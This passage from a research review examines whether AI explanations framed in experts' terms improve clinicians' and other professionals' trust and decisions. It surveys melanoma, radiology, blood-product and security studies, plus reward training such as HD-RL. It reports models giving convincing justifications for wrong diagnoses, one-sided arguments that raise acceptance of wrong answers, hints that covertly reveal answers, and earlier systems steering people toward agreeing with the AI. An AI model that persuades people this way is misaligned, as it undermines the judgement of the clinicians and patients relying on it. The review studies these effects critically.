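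In all 24 comparisons where the surgeons agreed, they chose the longer response, so we can't tell from these verdicts whether they preferred CLR-voyance for its clinical reasoning or for its length. The surgeons' median times per decision were 13 and 18 seconds, but a response of 8,300 characters is about 1,300 words and takes around five minutes to read. Each case involved three comparisons with the same CLR-voyance response, so the surgeons may have already read it in an earlier comparison, but even GPT-5's shorter response would take about two minutes. They probably didn't check the reasoning in most cases.

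The physicians' comments suggest that the difference was partly a matter of taste. One surgeon liked long responses because "missing something is medical negligence". A family doctor wanted the answer at the start and thought it unwise to order every possible test when resources are limited. Both views are reasonable, but training a model to suit one of these doctors would make its responses less satisfying to the other.

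Other complaints were about defects rather than taste. The same family doctor found the model's private deliberations, including words like "Hmm" and "Wait", in 35% of the answers they reviewed. In 14 cases the model described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the record was about someone else, such as a 74-year-old woman. One of the surgeons also found that the model gave a 91-year-old patient's age as 45.

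These comments come from a separate exercise in which the physicians graded CLR-voyance's responses against the rubrics. The surgeons graded its accuracy about 20 percentage points lower than the family doctors did, even though the surgeons had favoured the model much more in the head-to-head comparisons. The two groups graded responses about different patients, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that physicians who prefer a response also judge it to be accurate.

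### Clarity needs its own reward

The psychiatry model, by contrast, improved most in clarity. Its explanations became clearer in 64% of pairs and less clear in about 2.5%. Organization improved in 45% and got worse in 2%. Clinical content improved in 49% but got worse in 22%.

The reward probably explains much of this. The psychiatrists' rubric takes away a point for unclear or repetitive writing, while nothing in MedGuideX's reward favours concision. The judge model was also much better at recognizing clarity than clinical accuracy, and a model can learn more easily from a reliable score. In pairs where the judge and the clinicians each had a preference, they chose the same explanation in all 152 pairs for clarity, but in only 147 of 205 (72%) for clinical content. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

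The mortgage study also suggests that developers shouldn't expect clarity to improve by itself. The model wrote messages to applicants as well as explanations for loan officers. After training that rewarded only correct decisions, the messages became less polite and harder to read, with the average US school reading level rising from 6.9 to 9.4. Training a separate set of weights with a reward for readability and politeness then lowered the reading level to 6.0 and restored the politeness.

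Lin and colleagues used the same rubric for the reward and for the clinicians' ratings. Training scores often rise while quality falls, so it is encouraging that the clinicians saw improvements on the qualities the training had rewarded. But they rated only what the rubric covered, so if the rubric had left out something they cared about, such as a warning about suicide risk, the ratings would not have shown it.

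### Were the principles responsible?

None of the four studies had experts compare explanations from two versions of the same model, one trained with a reward for following experts' principles and the other with a reward for correct answers alone. This would be the most useful comparison.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version of their model using GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The version trained on the psychiatrists' rubric was one or two percentage points more accurate, but clinicians compared it only with the original model, not with the version rewarded for correct answers. The rubric-trained model had also had supervised fine-tuning on 7,112 psychiatry questions before reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement in its explanations may have come from the fine-tuning.

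Shen and colleagues also trained a version whose reward included a score for whether a judge model thought the reasoning was consistent with a relevant guideline. Its average accuracy across four medical tests was 56.2%, compared with 58.8% for the final MedGuideX, which was trained without that score. The physicians never saw this version's explanations, which might have been better even though its answers were slightly worse. They also didn't see explanations from the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, so we can't tell how much of MedGuideX's advantage over GPT-5.0 came from the training.

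Nagar and colleagues did compare their model, CLR-voyance, with the original model. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance 90% of the time and the family doctors 63%. But reinforcement learning with the rubrics was only one of the steps between the two models, and it raised the rubric score from 75.3% to 78.0%. The researchers then combined the trained model's weights with the original's, which raised the score to 84.9%. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from this merge, which depended on the earlier training. The physicians judged the trained model only after it had been merged.

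I therefore put more weight on the finding that training can produce explanations experts prefer than on any claim about why. Rewarding experts' criteria may well help, especially with clarity, but experts also preferred explanations from models rewarded only for being right.

The raters' task also differed from a doctor's usual one. In all three medical studies, raters had a correct or reference answer, and the physicians in *CLR-voyance* could also see what later happened to the patient. This information helps raters catch mistakes, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide without it whether to believe the model. The loan professionals read only a summary of the application and the two explanations, which is closer to their normal work, but they too were rating explanations rather than deciding on loans. Two of the three found the AI explanations somewhat more useful than their current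 practice and slightly easier to work with, and the third saw no real difference.

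## Do explanations in experts' own terms improve their trust and decisions?

Explanations in professionals' own terms often make them more willing to trust or follow a model that helps them make decisions. The evidence that their decisions improve is weaker. Two experiments with dermatologists tested similar explanations, and only the second found a clear gain in accuracy, of just under three percentage points.

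Comparing predictions with and without explanations can show that explaining helps, but not that using experts' terms does. To show that, a study would have to give a second group much the same information in other terms, and none of these studies quite does so.

### Naming the features of a melanoma

Early melanomas are hard to tell from ordinary moles, so dermatologists examine them under magnification for features such as thick branched lines or black dots near the edge. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to detect the same features. They gave 14 dermatologists 3,611 images with the correct diagnoses. For each image, the dermatologists picked from a fixed list the features that explained the diagnosis and marked where they were.

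The classifier learned to predict these features and to attend to the marked regions. It works much like a concept bottleneck model with a simple last step. If it detects at least two melanoma features, it diagnoses melanoma. It explains the diagnosis by naming the features, rating the evidence for each as strong or weak, and outlining them on the image. Most such systems use a coloured heatmap, but the dermatologists who advised on the design complained that heatmaps hid the lesion.

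The study had 116 participants, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each diagnosed 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, in three phases at least two weeks apart. Each participant saw the same lesions in every phase but wasn't told so. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that they diagnosed correctly.

| Phase | What clinicians saw | Balanced accuracy |
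|---|---|---|
| 1 | The image | 66.2% |
| 2 | The image and the system's diagnosis | 72.3% |
| 3 | The image, the diagnosis and the explanation | 73.2% |

The system's diagnosis raised accuracy by about six points. The explanation added only 0.9, which could easily be chance.

Chanda and colleagues report much larger effects on attitudes, with explanations raising clinicians' trust in the system's diagnoses by 17.5% and their confidence in their own by 12.3%. Both increases are statistically clear, but the scores in the paper imply that average trust rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale and average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The published figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which give a lot of weight to increases from a low score. For example, if one trust score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2,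 the average score is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%.

Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the system's diagnosis than on whether they got an explanation. It averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't.

### More trust in right and wrong advice

Clinicians accepted 77.1% of the system's diagnoses without explanations and 79.5% with them. Their acceptance of wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this second increase could be due to chance.

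These figures suggest why accuracy barely changed. Suppose the system diagnoses 81 of every 100 lesions correctly, in line with its balanced accuracy in testing. With explanations, clinicians would accept about 2.4 more diagnoses per 100, roughly 1.5 right and 0.9 wrong, for a net gain of about half a diagnosis. If they had accepted every diagnosis, their accuracy would have been about 81%, so they were still rejecting a lot of good advice and following some bad advice.

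The wording about strong and weak evidence was meant to show when to be careful. It had no visible effect on trust, which averaged 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

The study also tested whether clinicians trust a system more when it gives the reasons they would give. In the first phase, clinicians had explained their own diagnoses using the same list of features as the system, so the researchers could measure how much each clinician's reasons overlapped with the system's. If each named two features and one matched, the overlap score would be 0.5. The average score was low, at 0.27, but it was close to the 0.28 average between two clinicians looking at the same lesion.

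When clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if its reasons overlapped more with their own (a correlation of 0.23). The correlation was slightly negative for moles, at −0.1. The system's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the 14 annotators had chosen that label for most of the moles, and many participants disagreed with it. These weak correlations suggest that sharing an expert's reasons contributes only a little to their trust.

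Clinicians with more experience of this kind of examination, called dermoscopy, gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely practised it were most accurate when given only the diagnosis, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. This makes sense if the explanations use terms that only regular users of dermoscopy know well.

One weakness is that everyone saw the diagnoses without explanations before seeing them with explanations. By the third phase, they had already seen the lesions twice and the system's diagnoses once, so some of the increase in trust and confidence may come from familiarity.

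### What the dermatologists looked at

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a better classifier and a simpler task. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each, first with only the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation as well. There was no phase without AI. The researchers tracked eye movements, using webcams for 51 participants and a more precise dedicated device for 25, but didn't ask about trust or confidence.

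The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.013). Each diagnosed 16 lesions, so this is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was 3.2 percentage points in the webcam group and 2.3 in the smaller group, where it was not statistically significant.

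Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found an effect this time. Participants only had to diagnose, the classifier was more accurate (86.5% in testing, up from 81%), and the explanation included only the feature the system was most confident about. These are plausible, but the two studies may not disagree. Judging by its p-value, the first study's result is compatible with a gain of almost three points, so a true gain of one or two points would fit both.

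Dermatologists may also have improved partly by following a good system more often. In the 753 cases with usable eye-tracking data, they agreed with the system 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. The system was more accurate in testing than they were, so agreeing with it more would raise their accuracy even if they became no better at spotting its mistakes. The fixed order is a problem here too, since a second look at the same lesions might have helped by itself.

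The new classifier also differs from the old one in a way the dermatologists couldn't see. The old one computed its diagnosis from the features it detected. The new one predicts the diagnosis and the features separately, which let the researchers train it on images without feature annotations but also means it can diagnose melanoma for reasons that are not on the list. Its explanations came with better decisions, but they were less closely tied to the diagnosis than the earlier ones.

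A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, and researchers often treat a larger number of fixations as a sign of mental effort. The averages per lesion were:

| | Dermatologist agreed with the system | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Participants made over a third more fixations when the system disagreed with them, consistent with people looking harder when a second opinion contradicts them. They made about a sixth more when the system gave explanations. The researchers think explanations may have redirected effort towards understanding the system's reasons. But explanations also gave participants more to look at on the screen, and fixation counts can't distinguish effortful checking from ordinary reading. The counts don't suggest that explanations made the task less work.

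An apparent benefit of explanations for difficult lesions is probably an artefact of combining two kinds of eye tracker, one of which recorded more than twice as many fixations as the other. Without explanations, dermatologists made more fixations on lesions that divided their colleagues (a correlation of 0.14). With explanations, the correlation was 0.01 when the webcam and device groups were combined, but 0.13 within each group.

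### Experts' terms or more information?

Both melanoma studies compared an explanation with no explanation, while *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) also tested a second kind of explanation. SHAP is a widely used method that gives each input, such as a lab value, a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They decided each written case, received the system's advice in one of three forms, and then decided again.

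The study measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moves from the first decision towards the recommendation. If a doctor planned two units of blood, the system advised four and the doctor settled on three, the weight would be 0.5. The approximate averages were:

| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
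| Trust score | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The third version contained both the SHAP values and the clinical interpretation, although the study's summary describes the result as a clinical explanation doing better than SHAP. Doctors who saw this version may have preferred the clinical language, or they may have responded to having a fuller explanation of any kind. A fourth version with only the clinical interpretation would have helped show which.

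In surgical departments, doctors' trust scores rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as everyone else's, but these doctors did not clearly follow the system more. Their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. The other doctors did follow the system more, though not necessarily when it was right.

The format may also have played a part. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1 among members of the public and medical students, who said they understood and trusted the simpler method more. But when the researchers controlled for format, most of the advantage disappeared, and the rest seemed to come from a preference for text over charts. A clinical interpretation written in sentences might benefit from the same preference.

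A SHAP chart already names things a cardiologist cares about, but it doesn't help them interpret those things. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals needed to be told what a SHAP value was, but then mostly liked the charts. Many found that the important factors matched their experience. One said they would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, to matter most. Participants also asked for normal ranges.

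Naming the relevant factors may not be enough to increase experts' trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation to a recommendation did not significantly change health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

An experiment from the era of expert systems comes closer to isolating what makes an explanation persuasive, because it compared explanations with one another. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated system, with three types of explanation:

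- A trace lists the steps that led to the conclusion.
- A justification gives the reasons behind those steps.
- A strategy describes the overall plan for solving the problem.

In Swartout's digitalis program, for example, a trace would include the high calcium, and a justification would also explain why high calcium makes the drug more dangerous.

Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their views the most. Similarly, doctors in the blood-product study moved further towards the advice when the explanation interpreted the numbers for them. However, both studies measured acceptance. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. There, a persuasive justification for a wrong answer could do the most damage, because the mistake would be hard to catch.

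### Easier to act on, no easier to believe

Software developers look for security flaws with static analysers, which check code against a set of rules without running it. The warnings are often terse, and developers ignore many of them. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) leave detection to the analyser and have a language model explain each warning.

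Security trainers judged an earlier version of the tool by whether its explanations read like an expert's. As the researchers point out, that doesn't show whether the explanations help a developer act. For the new version, the researchers drew on a user study with 20 people and a workshop with 19 practitioners, only one of whom was a security expert. Participants wanted a short summary first, a clear link to the warning and the code, and fixes for their own project instead of textbook examples.

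In the new version, the language model must look up the rule that triggered the warning and read the relevant code before it writes anything. For a database attack, it might trace a user's input through the developer's own functions to the query that the input could corrupt, with a link to each step. The old version worked from the warning and a short extract of code.

Twenty-four people tried both versions. Half were assigned to start with the new one, which avoids the order problem in the melanoma studies. Most were not security specialists; ten were software developers, one was a security engineer, and 14 of the 24 had never used a static analyser. The results therefore apply more to professionals in a neighbouring field than to experts.

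| | Old version | New version | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | Easily |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | Possibly (p = 0.069) |
| Typical time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | Yes |
| Usability (out of 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | Unlikely |

Participants also used five-point scales to rate how actionable the next steps were, how much they trusted the assessment, and three other qualities. Actionability improved most, by 0.67 points, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing five ratings. Trust barely changed, rising by 0.04 points. The fixes participants proposed also seemed to improve, which makes the improvement in actionability more believable.

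In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code. The links helped them get to the right place faster. Two said the annotations made the work easier but did not make the assessment more believable, and 20 of the 24 thought the developer should still make the final judgement.

This may be a good outcome, because a reader who can check the code has less need to trust the tool. Following a value through a program is like tracing the path through Fok and Weld's maze. If they are right about verification, better explanations should help developers distinguish real flaws from false alarms. The study couldn't properly test this, because participants had only 15 minutes and judged just two or three warnings with each version.

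It also can't show which change was responsible, since the interface, layout and method of writing explanations all changed together. Participants mostly credited the organization into fixed sections, a short summary and optional detail.

### Accuracy comes first

The 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also judged the explanation separately from the answer. The interviewers showed them correct alerts about patients likely to deteriorate, each with two lists of contributing factors produced by different methods. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and the second left it out.

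Twelve of the 14 linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning, which matches the weak correlation for melanomas. But six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Conflicting lists didn't trouble most of them as long as the alert was right. One senior nurse would take any alert seriously, even with a poor explanation, and find out what was wrong with the patient.

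Eleven said trust grows with repeated use, as they see how often a system is right. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when a system is new. If so, short experiments could overstate how much explanations affect trust in the long run. The dermatologists saw at most 16 lesions per phase and had little chance to learn how reliable the system was, beyond the overall accuracy figures that participants in the first study received.

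In these interviews, clinicians described what they expect to do, and every alert they discussed was correct. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how the same clinicians would react to a wrong alert with an explanation that matched their thinking.

### Which outcomes moved

A dash means that the study reports no comparison for that outcome. The interviews are not included because they didn't measure a change.

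| Study | Ease of checking | Stated trust | Appropriate reliance | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | – | Rose slightly | No clear improvement | No clear change |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Unclear: more fixations | – | – | Rose by 2.8 points |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | – | Rose | –, though doctors followed more advice | – |
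| Johnson and colleagues | No clear change in time | No change | No clear change in judging warnings | Fixes possibly better |
| Ye and Johnson | – | Acceptance of advice rose | – | – |

Accuracy clearly improved in only one study, and none showed that professionals became better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

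## Can a convincing explanation mislead an expert, and can training on decisions help?

A convincing explanation can probably mislead an expert, though how easily seems to depend on the expert's knowledge and the explanation's format. In one experiment, radiologists often agreed with wrong advice when it was presented as a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar from their work. Training a model on people's decisions instead of their preferences is a promising remedy, but its main test so far used volunteers on a task very different from medicine.

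### Laypeople and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. An image classifier made each diagnosis, and participants saw it in one of four forms:

- Prediction only: the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it.
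- Heatmap: the diagnosis, with the most influential parts of the photograph highlighted.
- Similar images: the diagnosis, with other photographs that share it.
- Written explanation: the diagnosis, with a few bullet points by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

The classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers told GPT-4V to explain it, whether it was right or wrong. For explanations meant for the public, they also told GPT-4V to use the ABCDE rule, a dermatologists' checklist for melanoma that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. These explanations therefore followed an expert principle, but GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its answer.

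Members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the classifier was right about ten of them. The table shows by how many percentage points the participants' accuracy changed when they saw the classifier's advice.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
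| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they significantly widened the gap between right and wrong cases (p ≈ 0.03), although the difference within either group of cases could be due to chance.

The overall benefit depends on the classifier's accuracy, which was 83% in this test. If people reacted the same way to a worse classifier, written explanations would lose their advantage over the prediction alone once accuracy fell to about 58%. At that accuracy, people would do worse with either one than with no advice.

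In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation for its diagnosis was that the mole was asymmetrical. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited real criteria for features that were only partly present or hard to see. A rubric might not catch this, because asymmetry is on the dermatologists' list and the mole was abnormal.

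The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, and the classifier chose among 34 conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the classifier's advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever form the advice took.

### Were the physicians resilient?

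Accounts of the physicians' results conflict. The published abstract, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, describes the physicians as resilient and reports that they benefited whether or not the classifier was right. But TechFeed, a technology news site, describes the written explanations as harmful to them.

Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the published figures, which match the preprint's. The physicians still gained 17.7 points with a written explanation, compared with 25.8 with the prediction alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

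The evidence for resilience is also weaker than it sounds. The physicians were right about only one case in nine to begin with, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The task would also have hidden some effects of the advice. A layperson who gives up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one becomes less accurate, but a physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for the classifier's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times, the same as if they had ignored the advice.

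Xu and colleagues also counted how many participants were "deferential", meaning they got wrong every case the classifier got wrong. This measure has a similar problem, because a physician who ignores the classifier can still count as deferential. If such a physician has an 11.5% chance of being right about any case and sees two cases the classifier gets wrong, they will miss both about 78% of the time (0.885²). The definition therefore partly selects for low skill, so it isn't surprising that deferential physicians were less accurate on their own.

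The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Still, these physicians were not skin specialists. Chanda and colleagues tested dermatologists and found that their trust and confidence rose when explanations named the features of a melanoma.

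Physicians seemed more vulnerable when they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis. With written explanations, this order raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any form of advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls this a weak point in physicians' defences. The published abstract says only that advice shown first "may" anchor people's judgement. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

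Written explanations clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 with no AI. Physicians who can tell when their diagnosis is likely to be wrong know when to refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### A familiar format

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation formats among specialists working in their own field. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step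 reasoning.

Doctors call the ranked list a differential diagnosis and use it routinely, partly to avoid settling on one answer too early. Radiologists would probably have suggested this format if researchers had asked them for principles.

| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
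| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% with the first diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. With the ranked list, radiologists agreed with a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as with wrong advice in the other formats.

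One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and tumours in her liver. She had a melanoma that started in the eye. In the step-by-step version, GPT-4 linked the long blindness to an old problem in that eye and arrived at melanoma. The ranked list had five diagnoses, starting with metastatic carcinoma, and did not include melanoma.

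Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. Step-by-step reasoning follows a single path, and a doctor who sees a weak step can consider any other diagnosis. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step versions 189.

The evidence against the ranked list isn't conclusive. GPT-4 was wrong about seven patients when it gave a ranked list, five when it gave only a diagnosis, and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The last column therefore compares different patients, and some of the list's mistakes may have been easier to believe regardless of format. The column also counts any match between the radiologist's diagnosis and GPT-4's, including mistakes the radiologist would have made alone.

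The advantage in accuracy is uncertain too. Step-by-step reasoning beat the ranked list by 9.7 points, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, which could easily be chance. Part of the original gap probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, but an analysis that allowed for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

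However, the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the patients for whom the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Radiologists were then right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list, 90% with the diagnosis only and 78% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a set of just eight patients, and GPT-4 was probably right about nearly all of them, since the radiologists did so well with its advice. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about how radiologists respond to wrong advice, where the formats seemed to differ most.

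The simplest way to settle this would be to give radiologists the same wrong diagnosis in each format. For now, given the gap between 30% and 63–80%, developers shouldn't assume a format is safe just because experts use it themselves. The study doesn't show that unfamiliar formats are safer either, since doctors also reason step by step. Whether the format gives doctors something to check may matter more.

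### Preferred explanations and useful ones

Radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so a survey would have missed any difference in how well they worked.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In the first, from 2020, people's trust in and preference for different styles of explanation did not predict how well they performed on the same decisions. In the second, from 2021, the design that helped people most got the least favourable ratings. A study in which experts only rate explanations may therefore not show which explanations help them make better decisions.

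Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) measured both ratings and decisions in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Their participants were high-school graduates, not experts, who judged a model's answers to very hard science and maths problems. The researchers chose them because they could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

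| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

The one-sided argument got the best ratings but led people to accept the largest number of wrong answers. People also thought it explained the model's thinking best, although a different model had written it afterwards. Arguments for and against the answer were rated slightly lower, but they were the only addition that clearly improved both columns.

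With only 25 people in each group, most of these differences are weak evidence. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the gap between 54% and 47% could easily be chance. The abstract also overstates the results by saying that the model's reasoning made people accept more answers whether or not they were right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) when there was no explanation.

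A doctor can't verify a sepsis prediction on the spot either, but knows far more about sepsis than these participants knew about the problems, so might not be misled by a one-sided argument. A two-sided explanation would be easy to test with doctors. For example, it could cite a fever and raised lactate as reasons to expect sepsis, and normal blood pressure as a reason to doubt it.

### Rewarding the reader's decision

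If ratings are a poor guide to usefulness, a developer could reward explanations based on the decisions people make after reading them. Shu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a method called HD-RL.

Shu and colleagues describe two earlier systems, both from 2024, that predicted how people would react to explanations. Both used these predictions to steer people, one of them towards agreeing with the AI. HD-RL instead rewards an explanation when it makes the *correct* decision more likely, regardless of the AI's own answer.

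The task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 write a new version of each from a summary. The explanations were lists of hints, each beginning "Look for". They did not include a verdict, because the researchers wanted people to examine the post instead of deferring to the model.

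1. **Collect decisions.** Three leading language models wrote hints for 2,712 of the posts. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers on a public research website made 21,263 decisions with these hints in front of them. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
2. **Train a predictor.** A language model, Qwen 3.6, converts a post and its hints into a list of numbers. Five small neural networks use these to estimate the probability that a reader will answer "AI".
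3. **Train the explainer.** A second copy of Qwen 3.6 writes eight sets of hints for a new post. The predictor estimates how likely each set is to lead a reader to the correct answer, and GRPO makes the better sets more likely.

The reward for hints $e$ on a post $x$ whose true author is $y$ is

$$r_\phi(x,e,y) = \max\{\,1 + \log q_\phi(x,e,y),\; -5\,\}$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the predicted probability that a reader who sees the post and the hints will choose the correct answer. The −5 limits the effect of extreme predictions, and separate penalties discourage long hints and large departures from the original model.

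If $q_\phi$ is 0.5, the reward is 1 + ln 0.5, or about 0.31. The reward rises to 0.89 when $q_\phi$ is 0.9 and falls to −1.30 when $q_\phi$ is 0.1. Raising the chance of a correct decision from 0.1 to 0.5 adds almost three times as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, so the formula mostly penalizes hints that are likely to mislead readers.

The predictor correctly predicted 71% of individual decisions on new posts. A version given the posts without the hints got 61% right, so the hints helped predict what people decided.

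Shu and colleagues then tested the trained model on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. Each participant saw hints from one of four models, all based on Qwen 3.6 but trained in different ways. The figures adjust for post difficulty and participant skill.

| What the training favoured | All posts | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
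| Correct decisions by a simulated reader | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers by the model itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that an AI judge preferred | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL's overall lead of more than eight points is too large to be due to chance. Most of that lead came from posts written by AI. On posts written by people, only the lead over the AI judge's preferences was statistically clear.

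For the version in the second row of the table, the researchers replaced all 21,263 human decisions with decisions by a language model playing a reader. The simulated reader got 76.4% of the original posts right, compared with 51.3% for real people. Because it could already spot AI writing, it wasn't much use for finding out which hints help people who can't. Simulating experts in the same way could save their time, but a language model playing a physician could have the same flaw.

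Training on the AI judge's preferences produced the worst hints. Even for posts written by AI, 84% of the hints it preferred drew attention to signs of a human author, such as informal language. This shows that an AI's preferences can be a bad reward, but the trial didn't test human preferences, which might have worked better. The version trained this way also used a different training method, direct preference optimization, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

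### Understanding or hidden advice?

Hints can reveal an answer without stating it. Shu and colleagues give two possible hints for the same AI-written post. The first is to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggests an AI, and the second is to look for "informal emotive language", which suggests a person. Both then quote much the same words from the post.

Readers seem to have picked up on such wording. In the original 21,263 decisions, they identified AI-written posts 65% of the time when the hints used words associated with AI, and 37% of the time when the hints used words associated with people.

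The trained model's hints also seem to give away the answer. For an AI-written post about a supposed student who had to design a computer processor, the hints included "carefully balanced disclaimers", "emotionally calibrated appeals" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". The words *balanced*, *calibrated*, *smooth* and *structured* are all on the researchers' list of terms that point to AI, so a reader could identify the post as AI-written without looking at it.

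If that is how the hints work, a plain verdict would probably work better. The version trained to give correct answers identified the author of 85.7% of test posts. Anyone who always believed it would have been right far more often than the people given HD-RL's hints, who were right 63.7% of the time. No group in the trial saw a plain verdict, so we don't know how many people would have believed one.

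The study also had no group without hints. In the other three groups, people did worse than chance on AI-written posts, perhaps because the hints pushed them towards the wrong answer. HD-RL's lead may therefore come partly from misleading people less. It could be better than other ways of training a model to write hints, yet little better than giving no hints.

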